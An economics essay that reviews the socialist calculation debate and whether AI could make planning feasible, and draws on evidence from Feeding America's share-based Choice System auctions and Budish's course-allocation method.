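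In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI must be for its profits to pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP. AI must be five to six times as productive as existing automation if the government receives 15 percent of AI profits, or about three times as productive if it receives 33 percent. Less competition makes the transfer easier to fund because it raises profits. A government that depended on those profits would therefore have a reason to tolerate markups that make prices misleading.

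It is uncertain whether a government would choose a generous transfer. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) discusses an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who see a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi points out that such proposals assume a working human government whose taxes get paid.

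Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a government would stay responsive. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI needs them much less. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the text and other output of AI models, compares a state funded this way to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend much of their oil income on subsidies and public jobs. They illustrate a different risk, that a government can be generous to its citizens while giving them little say in how much they get.

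## Whether producers need market prices at all: the calculation debate

If the transfer is generous and people spend it freely, the prices of bread, swims and theatre tickets reflect what people will give up for them. But producers must also choose between copper and steel, or between a dam and a coal mine, which households don't buy. In a market economy, firms bid against each other for these things, which sets their prices. A price-guided planner controls all of them, so there is no bidding to set prices. Mises, Lange and Hayek disagreed about whether a planner could still use them sensibly without those market prices.

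### Mises on cigars and coal mines

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a state that owns all the means of production and gives everyone a bundle of coupons for consumer goods. People then trade what they receive, so a beer drinker might give up soft drinks for more beer. Money can develop to make trading easier, and the state has to respect the exchange rates that emerge. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, a state that hands out three cigarettes in place of a cigar short-changes everyone who gets the cigarettes. The state should also produce more of whatever people want more.

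Mises accepted that people on equal allowances would reveal their tastes for consumer goods. His objection concerned machines and materials. Because the state never trades a machine, he wrote, "it will be impossible to determine its monetary value". The planners may know they want 1,000 hectolitres of wine without knowing the cheapest way to make it.

One of Mises's examples is a choice between using a river to generate electricity and extending a coal mine. Suppose that, for the same amount of electricity, the dam takes 500 tonnes of steel and 100 of copper, while the mine takes 300 of steel and 200 of copper. The dam is the better choice only if a tonne of copper is worth more than two tonnes of steel. Household purchases don't directly show whether it is. Mises argued that without prices for such goods, complicated production would be "gropings in the dark".

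### Lange's board

In 1908 the economist Enrico Barone had shown that a socialist state could in principle calculate the right prices by solving a large set of equations. In the 1930s Lange proposed a way to find them by trial and error instead. People would choose freely what to buy, and a central board would set prices for machines and materials. Factory managers would have to treat these prices as fixed, use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would raise an input's price if it ran short and lower it if stocks piled up.

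Lange argued that "price" can mean either the rate at which people exchange two goods in a market or, more generally, the "terms on which alternatives are offered" (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993, *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*). He held that managers need prices only in the general sense, and that a board can supply those.

Dina, Emil and Faye's economy shows how this would work. As before, they spend 150 on each good, and the economy has 300 units of energy. Making a unit of A takes 2 units of energy, and making a unit of B takes 1. The board knows none of these figures except the energy supply.

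| Board's energy price | Prices of A and B | Households buy (A, B) | Energy needed | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.60 and 0.80 | 93.75, 187.5 | 375 | Raise the price |
| 1.25 | 2.50 and 1.25 | 60, 120 | 240 | Lower the price |
| 1.00 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 75, 150 | 300 | Keep it |

The board ends up with the same prices and output as competing firms, without learning anyone's tastes or how factories make A. But the example favors Lange. If everyone shared the tastes of Gus and Hana, whose demand pushed the price of bread away from its balance, the board's rule could do the same.

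Lange's scheme is close to the price-guided planner. Britain's wartime points rationing, in which officials adjusted the points prices of scarce foods, was a working example of such a scheme for consumer goods. By 1967 Lange thought computers had made even trial and error unnecessary. He wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

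### How a planner can price copper

Solving the equations also gives a shadow price for every scarce input, whether or not anyone trades it. Kantorovich, who devised planning methods for the Soviet Union, called these prices "objectively determined valuations" (Dapprich and Greenwood, *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2024).

Suppose the three-person economy also has 60 units of copper. Factories can still make a unit of A from 2 units of energy, but they can also make it from 1 unit of energy and 1 of copper. Households value a unit of A at two units of B. The best plan uses all the copper to make 60 units of A, makes another 30 from energy alone, and uses the remaining 180 units of energy to make 180 units of B.

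With one more unit of energy, the economy could make one more B, so energy has a shadow price of 1, measured in units of B. One more unit of copper would save a unit of energy, which could make one more B, so copper is also worth 1. Now an engineer proposes making A from 1.2 units of energy and 0.5 of copper. At the shadow prices these inputs are worth 1.7, while the inputs for both existing methods are worth 2, so the new method is worth using. Mises had asked how planners could decide "whether this or that method of production is the more profitable". Here they can decide using shadow prices, although nobody has ever sold any copper. If many factories adopt the new method, the planners have to recalculate, because the value of copper will change.

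The calculation starts from the rate at which households trade A for B. If they would give up only 1.5 units of B for a unit of A, making A from energy alone would no longer be worthwhile, and copper would be worth 0.5 instead of 1. A planner can therefore do without a market for copper much more easily than without a market for A. Any mistake about what A is worth to households would carry over into the planner's values for the inputs.

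### Hayek's objection

The planner in this example also knew every method of production and how much copper there was. Hayek thought this assumed away the main problem. In a 1945 essay, he argued that the data for such a calculation are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and a trader knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and some of it is useful only for a few hours.

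Hayek had already criticised Lange's scheme in 1940. How close an economy gets to the right prices, he wrote, "depends entirely on the speed with which the adjustments can be made", and he expected a central board to be slower than a market. Wrong prices also do harm while the board is still searching for the right ones. When it charges 0.80 for energy, factories ask for 375 units and there are only 300. In a market, the energy goes to whoever will pay most, but the board needs some other rule for deciding who goes short, and a factory that gets too little may then fail to supply others.

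Lange's board would also have to check whether managers had really found the cheapest methods, which would require knowing about methods the managers had not used. Hayek later emphasised that some knowledge does not exist until competition produces it. Nobody knows the cheapest way to heat a pool until rivals have tried several, so managers who have had no reason to try different methods can't tell the board which is cheapest.

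Many economists once thought that Lange had won. Boettke, Candela and Truitt recall in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* that Robert Heilbroner, a leading socialist economist, announced in 1990 that "Mises was right", pointing to the waste caused by Soviet pricing. But Soviet planners used commands rather than Lange's pricing rule, so their failure is weak evidence against the rule. Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle.

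### Why even a planner ends up with prices

In 2006 Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that any exchange of messages guaranteed to find an efficient allocation must also reveal supporting prices, prices at which everyone would choose what the allocation gives them. The theorem applies to both markets and planners.

The proof is short when there is only one good. Suppose one theatre seat is left and should go to whoever values it more, but Ana and Ben each know only their own value. Whatever messages they send a planner, a range of values remains possible for each of them. If Ana's value could be as low as 7 and Ben's as high as 9, the planner could be wrong to give Ana the seat. The planner can be certain that Ana should have it only if her lowest possible value is at least as high as Ben's highest. At any price between those two values, Ana would buy the seat and Ben would not.

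So a planner that reliably finds the best allocation will know prices, even if it calls them something else. But the theorem doesn't require anyone to trade. The planner could instead use shadow prices or honest answers to a long list of questions. The theorem measures only how much information people must send and doesn't address whether they have reason to lie.

The theorem isn't an argument for markets either. When goods come in whole units, and the value of one depends on which others a person has, supporting prices may have to apply to whole bundles and differ from person to person. With 20 such goods there are 1,048,575 possible bundles. In the worst case, the messages must contain as many numbers as a complete description of one person's tastes. A market with one price per good doesn't gather that much information, so it can't guarantee an efficient result. If goods are finely divisible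 and people prefer mixtures to extremes, one price per good is enough.

The theorem also assumes that the planner can't infer anything about Ana's value from Ben's. If the planner already knew that Ana always values the theatre twice as highly as Ben does, it could give her the seat without learning a price. A planner that predicts people's tastes well might use many such shortcuts, but it would still need evidence to make those predictions.

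### Moving knowledge to headquarters

Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot is much weaker if their knowledge can be transferred to others. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model what happens when AI makes this possible.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running two cafés. All three decide how much effort to put in before they divide the income, and each one's share depends on what they could earn with fewer partners or alone. Ownership therefore affects how hard they work. Two numbers decide which arrangement is better:

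- λ is the coordination gain. It is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α is local autonomy. It is the share of that effort's value, without the coordination gain, that a manager who owns the café could earn without headquarters.

Let v be the value of a little more effort when a manager works with headquarters and only one café. Part of the manager's reward for this effort is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is λv/6 if headquarters owns both, and v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one. Managers therefore work harder under central ownership if

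λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to produce more if this condition holds, and may produce more even if the condition fails. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to produce more when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent.

The result changes if each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. When headquarters deals with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing without the other manager's knowledge, so the coordination gain disappears from the comparison. Local ownership is then better, because managers work harder as owners and headquarters works equally hard either way. This formalizes Hayek's argument. If AI can copy what the managers know, the cafés become useful to headquarters again, and the original condition applies.

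AI can also help headquarters keep track of more cafés. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of them, central ownership is certain to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples that predate today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers used live sales data to decide what each shop stocked.

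Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also bring central knowledge to local decision-makers. Staff at a café chain's headquarters often know more about marketing and supply than staff at its branches, and AI could give that knowledge to an independent owner. AI could also let one person do the work of a department, and it might spread quickly to nearly everyone. Goldfarb has "quibbles" about drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of how firms organise themselves.

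That caution seems right, and the imagined economy adds another reason for it. The term 3α arises because owning a café gives a human manager more reason to work. An AI manager might work equally hard whoever owned the café, which would remove one advantage of local ownership. But if AI managers can share everything they know, a local one could know whatever headquarters knows, and we could then infer little about who should make the decisions from who holds the knowledge.

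### Whether tastes can travel too

The model is about what managers know. A café manager's knowledge of local tastes might well move to headquarters, but the tastes themselves are harder to centralise. Walmart's head office analysed sales records centrally to learn what people wanted, but it still depended on customers making purchases.

An oven has a running cost whether or not anyone asks about it, but Ana may not know whether she would give up five swims for an evening at the theatre until she faces the choice. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) explains that Hayek's followers make this point about consumers in general. They may overstate it, because people can often predict their own choices, but nobody can copy a preference that Ana has not yet formed.

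Headquarters can also check a report about an oven by running the oven, but it can't check Ana's report that she badly wants more theatre tickets. If a planner hands out tickets according to such reports, she has reason to exaggerate, whereas if she has to pay for tickets, exaggerating leaves her less money for swims.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may never learn preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, though they expect AI to bring machines closer. Even a very good model of Ana's tastes would need new evidence as her tastes changed. AI can therefore make the information from purchases easier to collect and use, but it doesn't make purchases unnecessary.

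### Is planning a computing problem?

Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, has predicted that big data will make a planned economy possible. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, reply that better computing cannot replace competition as a way of discovering new knowledge. They argue that such proposals repeat Lange's mistake of treating a problem of knowledge as one of calculation. Once we assume "perfect knowledge and static conditions", they say, the problem is "solved by hypothesis". They see the market as "a social learning process", which a computer can't run in advance because the facts it would need don't exist yet.

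Supporters of planning have made progress on the calculation itself. In tests, the time a standard method took to find the best plan grew with roughly the cube of the number of products, so ten times as many products took about a thousand times as long. Paul Cockshott developed a method whose running time seems to grow only slightly faster than the number of products. He projected that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for an economy with 200 million products in 22 minutes. Spyridon Samothrakis's *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) reports that ordinary hardware could easily plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in physical units, without prices.

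Cockshott extrapolated his figure from small test economies. But if it is even roughly right, a planner could update its plan every day, which would answer much of Hayek's complaint about speed. Dapprich and Greenwood also reject the claim that planners must know the efficient production methods from the start. Planners can give the computer a long list of workable methods, and it will select the ones worth using, as it did with the copper.

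Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that existing planning models only set totals for whole sectors. Instructions for each factory would take far more computing. They suggest that the planner could instead send out shadow prices and let local producers combine them with what they know, as the engineer with the new way of making A did. Their proposal is a good reply to Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, because the engineer needed only two numbers from the planner and didn't have to explain the method first. But it assumes that local producers want to reduce costs.

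Much of this literature keeps some form of consumer market. In Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal, shops raise or lower the price of each good until supply matches demand, and people pay in tokens that they can't pass on to anyone else. The planner then makes more of the goods that sell for more than they cost. Lambert, Fegley, Boettke and Candela object that consumers' valuations would still be missing, or that planners couldn't discover them as they change. The first part of that objection fails against this proposal, because the planner gets valuations from what people buy. The second part is stronger, because the scheme assumes that demand next month will be close to demand last month, though firms often make the same assumption.

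Cottrell and Cockshott measured cost in hours of labour. That measure would be of little use if machines did nearly all the work, because a swim and an evening at the theatre would both take almost no labour, however much land and energy they used. Dapprich's version uses shadow prices instead, which would still work if nobody had a job.

### A planner against a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares a planner and two kinds of market in the same simulated economies, which have 150 sectors that supply each other, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3 percent, works out how much every sector must make, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output to expected profits over ten rounds, while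 prices respond to shortages. The second market, called a "meta-market", has smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption.

| Measure (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, first 10 economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, 5 further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
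| Average loss, 100 extra economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat both markets in every economy. Fernández Salguero also used a search program to look for conditions, such as cyberattacks, corruption and sudden changes in tastes, that would make the planner lose to the meta-market. The program found none, although it tried only 18 steps in each of five kinds of economy.

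This result is hardly surprising, because the rules strongly favoured the planner. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm and none could enter, whereas in a real market unmet demand would attract new firms. The planner could supply every sector. It also had a rule, which the markets lacked, that raised essential supplies towards 94 percent of demand where capacity allowed. The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero and counted everything the planner made as available to households, including goods that other factories needed. Fernández Salguero points out all of these problems and concludes that the results do not show that planning is better.

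The simulation also assumes that the planner already largely knows what people want, which matters even more for the question of how producers learn this. Each economy starts with a fixed list of how much of every good people want. The planner gets a slightly inaccurate copy of the list, and the scoring program counts shortfalls from the original. Households respond to prices but have no budgets, so they never reveal what they would give up to get more of something. A fairer version would hide the list and give both sides only receipts.

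### Goods that nobody has been offered

The simulation leaves out new goods. It treats poor innovation as a penalty in the score, and neither firms nor the planner can invent anything. But Hayek's idea of discovery matters most for new goods, because no record of purchases can include them.

Suppose an engineer thinks of a pool with artificial waves. No such pool existed in any past month, which is as if a visit had cost more than anyone could afford. We therefore can't tell from Ana's receipts whether she would pay 50 for a visit or nothing. An AI system could guess from her spending on swims and seaside holidays, and Dapprich and Greenwood suggest using machine learning to forecast demand. But the less a new good resembles existing ones, the less reliable the guess is.

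The economist Robert Murphy has argued that this makes planning impossible even in theory, because a planner would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Cottrell, Cockshott and Greg Michaelson replied that markets don't consider infinitely many products either, since a finite number of entrepreneurs can each consider only a finite number of ideas. Their reply defeats the claim about infinity but leaves open who chooses the few ideas that the economy tries.

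A market has an advantage in funding new ideas, because an inventor whom one investor turns down can go to another. If each investor independently recognises and funds a good idea 30 percent of the time, a good idea shown to ten investors has a 97 percent chance of being funded. But more investors also waste more money on bad ideas. If each funds a given bad idea 5 percent of the time, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten will fund it.

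Cottrell and Cockshott propose a similar arrangement for planners, an "innovation budget" that reserves a fixed share of society's resources for experiments. Two or more separate agencies would control it. With the same figures, two agencies would fund 51 percent of good ideas. A planner could set up ten agencies but would have to let them disagree. Competing firms could also lose their advantage if they all relied on the same AI model to judge ideas, because ten investors who always agree fund no more good ideas than one. Independent judgment therefore matters more here than who owns the firms.

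Once a wave pool is built, a price-guided planner can test demand for it much as a firm would, by charging for visits and seeing how many people come. If Ana gives up three swims to go, the planner learns something that no earlier data contained. A planner that assigned visits could ask her afterwards whether she enjoyed herself, but her answer wouldn't show how many swims she would have given up for the visit. Finding out whether people want new goods therefore depends on letting them buy the goods, but not on having a market for inputs such as pumps and concrete.

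An economy also needs a way to stop building wave pools that nobody uses. Mises argued that only owners with their own wealth at stake would move capital out of failing projects and into better ones. Cottrell and Cockshott disagree. They expect experts to care enough about their reputations, though they accept that planners must be able to close enterprises that waste resources. Dapprich and Greenwood regard incentives as an open question that will matter more as computers solve the other problems of planning. AI managers might not need the prospect of wealth to work hard, but one that keeps misjudging what people want could still waste a lot of resources. A firm that keeps making this mistake eventually runs out of money unless someone rescues it, whereas a planner has to decide to stop funding its own projects.

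## Evidence from allowances in virtual currency: food banks and university courses

Feeding America, a non-profit that distributes donated food across the United States, has run something close to a price-guided planner since 2005. It gives regional food banks an allowance in a currency it invented, and they spend it on truckloads of food. Some universities allocate places on courses in a similar way. In both cases the allowance is unearned, like a flat transfer, but recipients can spend it only on the food or course places being allocated.

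### The old queue

Feeding America's network has about 210 regional food banks. Most are warehouses that supply local food pantries and soup kitchens. A typical donation is a truckload of one product, such as 25,000 pounds of tinned fruit that Walmart doesn't need in Georgia.

Canice Prendergast's *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) describes how Feeding America used to allocate donated food. Each food bank had a "Goal Factor", a measure of need based mainly on how many poor people lived in its area. Feeding America offered each load to the food bank that had received the least food relative to its Goal Factor. If that food bank didn't accept within four to six hours, the offer passed to the next in line. A refused load still counted as food received, so refusing moved a food bank back in line. Only a few food banks could consider a load before the food spoiled or the donor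 lost patience.

The queue allocated food as its designers intended, and a food bank with a Goal Factor 10 percent higher received about 10 percent more. But the formula counted a pound of crisps the same as a pound of peanut butter, and it didn't account for what food banks already had. About three quarters of their food came from other sources, mainly local donors, and Feeding America knew little about it, a small-scale example of Hayek's problem of local knowledge. Feeding America once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

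Selling the food for dollars would have shown who wanted what, but the best food would have gone to the food banks best at raising money. Feeding America therefore asked a committee of food bank directors, staff and economists, including Prendergast, to design a different system. One of the directors, John Arnold, was sceptical of any kind of market. "I am a socialist," he told Prendergast. "That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the new system's keenest users.

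### Bidding with shares

The committee's solution, the Choice System, uses a currency called shares. Each food bank started with shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. Every weekday, Feeding America posts truckloads of food online, about 50 when Prendergast described the system. Food banks submit sealed bids by noon for one batch and by 4 pm for another. The highest bidder gets the load and pays what it bid. Bidders can look up past prices for similar loads.

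At midnight, Feeding America returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to their Goal Factors. If the food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one that accounts for 2 percent of the total need gets 200 shares that night, even if it bought nothing. Saved shares keep their value, so a food bank with a full warehouse can wait for something it needs. Feeding America also issues more shares when the total weight of food grows, to keep average prices steady.

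Several rules protect small food banks. Sealed bids prevent a large food bank from assigning someone to watch the website and outbid everyone at the last minute. Two or more food banks can bid together and split a truckload. Food banks with below-average need, which tend to be small, can borrow shares without interest and repay them with at least half of the shares they receive each night. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 percent of winning bids used credit, mostly for expensive food.

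Bids can also be negative, down to −2,000 shares. A food bank that bids −500 for a load of fizzy drinks earns 500 shares for taking it, provided nobody else will take it for less. The negative price shows how much of a burden the drinks are, whereas unsold drinks in an ordinary shop would show only that nobody wanted more of them at the listed price.

Food banks therefore have roughly equal budgets for each person in need, so the shares resemble a flat transfer. But someone has to estimate need first, and the estimate can miss a factory closure or a hurricane. The committee set up an appeals panel for such cases, but by 2017 no food bank had used it.

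### What the bids revealed

The bids showed that food banks valued some foods far more than others, although the old queue had treated all food as equally valuable. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost the same as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Nappies and pasta were also expensive, while drinks cost about an eighth as much as the median kind of food. The exact ratios depend on the method. An earlier draft, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016), put a pound of cereal at 143 pounds of produce after adjusting for other features of the loads and leaving out negative prices.

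Vegetable prices were this low because most food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors, so another truckload was worth little to them, not because they considered vegetables nearly worthless in general. Shop prices would not have revealed this, because they reflect what shoppers want rather than what food banks lack.

A price can also be low when the buyer wants the good very much. Suppose a food bank in Tennessee badly needs lettuce, and a truckload becomes available nearby. Food banks further away don't bid, because they can get produce closer to home almost every day. The Tennessee food bank can therefore win with a very low bid. The price in an auction like this depends on how much the rivals want the load, and the winner may want it far more.

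The bids also come from food bank directors, not from the people who eat the food. Prendergast notes in the draft that these people often like fizzy drinks very much, but that the drinks have little nutritional value and are expensive to transport. The drinks' low price therefore reflects transport costs, how much the food banks already have, and perhaps directors' views about nutrition. If people could spend the shares themselves, fizzy drinks might well cost more.

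Once food banks could choose, they chose very differently from one another. Prendergast divides foods into expensive and cheap kinds, and calls food banks that buy more than the average amount of expensive food "food rich". Ignoring differences in how much they saved, the average purchases per year were:

| | Cheap food (pounds) | Expensive food (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, as under the old queue | 1,910,000 | 573,000 |
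| Food-rich food banks | 1,150,000 | 685,000 |
| Food-poor food banks | 2,300,000 | 514,000 |

The food-rich food banks gave up almost seven pounds of cheap food for each extra pound of expensive food, and the food-poor ones did the reverse. Both groups could still have afforded their old mix at these prices, so revealed preference implies that each preferred its new mix.

Some food banks hardly used their shares, which helped the others because fewer bids mean lower prices. Feeding America stops giving a food bank more shares once it has saved 200,000. But a food bank that doesn't spend its allowance isn't constrained by its budget, so its purchases reveal little about what it would give up for the food. If shares could also buy lorries or pay the rent, these food banks would probably have spent them. A flat transfer could buy nearly anything, so fewer people would leave it unspent.

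The auctions still run twice a day. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* describes a Missouri food bank's bidding in late 2025, when a government shutdown had disrupted programmes that give baby formula to families. The food bank won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares, but a load of formula went to New York for 40,000. In Prendergast's averages for 2005 to 2011, baby food had sold for fewer shares per pound than snacks. A planner that relied on those averages would have missed the sudden shortage of formula.

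### Did supply follow the prices?

The amount of food in the system rose after the change. According to Prendergast's draft, Feeding America allocated 200 to 220 million pounds a year before 2005 and an average of 350 to 370 million a year from 2006 to 2011. In the first seven months, food banks bought 192 million pounds, compared with about 140 million over the same months in a normal year.

The timing suggests that the Choice System caused much of the increase. Feeding America could find takers faster, so it could accept donations it might once have turned down. But Prendergast cautions that other things may have changed at the same time, and that some of the extra food would have reached charities anyway.

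However, donations can increase without including more of the food that people want. Walmart receives no shares for its donations, so a high price for cereal gives it no reason to donate more cereal. Prendergast suggested that Feeding America could use the prices to decide which companies to ask for donations. There are no data on the kinds of food companies donated before 2005, but from 2005 to 2011 the mix changed little from year to year, even though some foods cost many times as many shares as others.

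Prices did give food banks a reason to supply food, because they can sell their own surplus through the auctions and keep most of the shares they earn. They sold about 12 million pounds of food a year, which fetched about 50 percent more than the average food, but this was a small part of the total. Feeding America could not shift resources from produce to cereal, as competing producers or a planner guided by prices would. The Choice System is therefore good evidence that an allowance can reveal what recipients want, but weak evidence about whether production would respond.

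### How much the food banks gained

Sam Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimates how much better the Choice System is than the old queue. It covers both winning and losing bids from 26,617 auctions involving 165 food banks between January 2014 and October 2017.

Altmann couldn't see what food banks had in their warehouses, but could infer it from how they bid. After winning a load of one type of food, a food bank was 35 percent less likely to bid for that type over the following days, but only 3 percent less likely to bid for other types. It probably had enough of that food and was waiting until it had given some away, since a shortage of shares would have made it bid less often for every type.

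Altmann used patterns like these to model each food bank's needs and simulate what would have happened under the old queue. Altmann expresses the value of each system in tons of food a day, on a scale where zero means that Feeding America distributes nothing and 320 is the value of the Choice System, which handles about 320 tons a day. The old queue scores 215. The difference of 105 tons is 32.7 percent of the total supply, and on average across the simulations, 87.9 percent of food banks are better off under the Choice System. Most of the others had done well under the queue because they accepted almost anything that other food banks refused.

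Altmann then changed the old queue into the Choice System one step at a time:

| How food banks get the food | Value (tons a day) | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Old queue: about ten food banks can consider each load | 215 | |
| Longer queue: every food bank can consider each load | 232 | 17 (16%) |
| Auctions of one load at a time | 270 | 38 (36%) |
| Auctions of a whole day's loads together | 320 | 50 (48%) |

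The third row shows the value of bidding. A food bank in a queue can only accept or refuse a load, so the load goes to the first one that wants it at all. In an auction, food banks also signal how much they want the load, and it goes to the one that wants it most.

The last step adds the most, and it concerns timing. Suppose a food bank has room for one more truckload. In the morning Feeding America offers it rice, and the food bank accepts because it doesn't know what will come next. In the afternoon it is offered pasta, which it needs much more, but its warehouse is now full. If it had seen both loads together, it would have bid for the pasta and left the rice to another food bank.

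Much of the gain therefore did not come from bidding itself. A planner that assigned food without prices could still show everyone the full list of loads before they chose. We can't tell from the simulations how much this would help on its own, though, because Altmann measured the benefit of batches only with auctions already in place. Batches without bids were too computationally difficult to simulate. The estimates are also imprecise, with plausible gains of 4 to 66 tons from bidding and 16 to 83 tons from batches.

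Letting food banks refuse food mattered even more. Altmann also simulated a planner that assigned loads at random, in proportion to need, and let food banks refuse only when their stocks were higher than they had ever been under the Choice System. This was worse than distributing no food at all, because storage costs exceeded the benefits. The size of the harm depends on how the model treats very full warehouses, for which there was little data. But a planner that assigns goods directly clearly needs to let recipients refuse them.

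### How far to trust these estimates

An earlier version of Altmann's study, *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*, estimated the gain at 17.1 percent, about half the later figure. In the later version's model, food banks can collect less food locally when their stocks are high. This makes choice more valuable, because food banks can use their shares for food they can't easily get elsewhere.

Prendergast's estimates also changed. In the 2016 draft, Prendergast concluded that choice nearly doubled the value of each pound of food. In the published version, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimated that it made the food 21 percent more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing food closer to home, and small food banks obtained 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones. All four estimates suggest that choice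 helped, but how much remains very uncertain.

Both economists infer the value of food from what food banks chose, not from how well people ate. Adding up the gains also requires comparing them across food banks, the same difficulty that arose with Dina, Emil and Faye. Altmann estimates that an extra share was worth up to four times as much to some food banks as to others.

It also matters whether food banks' needs differ permanently or change from week to week, because a planner could learn from old records that Idaho has plenty of potatoes but would need new evidence to discover that it has run out of milk. Prendergast's draft attributed more than 80 percent of the gain to lasting differences, whereas the 2017 article attributes much of the value to temporary adjustments. Altmann's results fit the later view. In Altmann's model, changing stocks explain 93 percent of the variation in bids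 that other factors leave unexplained.

Feeding America eventually managed without auctions where food banks' wants were stable. About eighteen months into the period that Altmann studied, it stopped auctioning fresh produce and began sending it to one or two urban food banks, which had already been taking almost all of it. The auctions had shown where the produce should go, and after that a simple rule was enough. However, the rule would not reveal whether another food bank had begun to need more produce.

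### Bidding for courses

Universities have a similar problem when too many students want the same courses. Many business schools give each student a fixed number of points to bid with, and the highest bidders get the seats.

Suppose Ana has 100 points and bids 60 for a finance course and 40 for one on negotiation. She loses the first to someone who bid 61 and the second to someone who bid 41. She is left with no courses and 100 points that, unlike money, she can't use outside the auction. This gives her a strong reason to guess what others will bid and to avoid courses she expects to lose. Her bids therefore reveal a mixture of what she wants and what she thinks other students want.

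Food banks face less of this problem, because they can save their shares and bid again the next day. Prendergast thinks the Choice System works largely because food arrives steadily and bidders expect to keep taking part indefinitely. People who live on a monthly transfer would be more like food banks than students in this respect.

In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed a method that spares students the guesswork. Students report how much they value each course, and a computer chooses their schedules. It gives everyone a nearly equal budget of tokens and looks for prices at which the courses are almost exactly full when each student gets the best schedule their tokens can buy. The procedure resembles Lange's board, except that the computer simulates the customers. Economists call the result an approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

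The budgets must differ slightly because seats can't be divided. If Ana and Ben both want the last seat in finance most and both have exactly 100 tokens, then at any price either both can afford it or neither can. If Ana has 101 tokens and Ben has 100, only Ana can afford it at a price of 100.5. She gets the seat only by luck, but Ben loses only that seat and can spend his whole budget on other courses.

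Even then, the courses may not fill exactly. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) measures the error as

α = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ²),

where zⱼ is the number of students too many in course j, or the number of empty seats if the course has a positive price. If one course has three students too many and another, with a positive price, has four empty seats, the error is 5. Budish proved that when each student takes at most k of M courses, there are always prices with an error no larger than √(kM/2). For students who take 5 of 50 courses, that is about 11, however many students there are. In a large school this is a small error, but a course that is over capacity might still break fire regulations.

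Finding the prices can also take a lot of computing. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) cites an estimate that Ohio State University would need 20 times as much computing time as Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) says that Course Match, the commercial software based on Budish's method, is not guaranteed to find prices that keep every course within its capacity.

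### Can students say what they want?

The method works only if students can describe their preferences accurately. Budish (2015), in *Can “Complex” Market Designs Make it from Theory to Practice?*, acknowledged that people might reasonably doubt whether such a complicated method could work in a real school.

Budish and Judd Kessler tested this with students at Wharton in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022). Students could give each of 25 courses a value and adjust the value of any pair. A student might value statistics at 60 and machine learning at 80, then add 20 for taking both. The researchers also asked students to choose between pairs of complete schedules, as a separate check on their preferences.

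Overall, students preferred the schedules from Budish's method to those from Wharton's existing points auction, and they envied each other's schedules less. The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the method.

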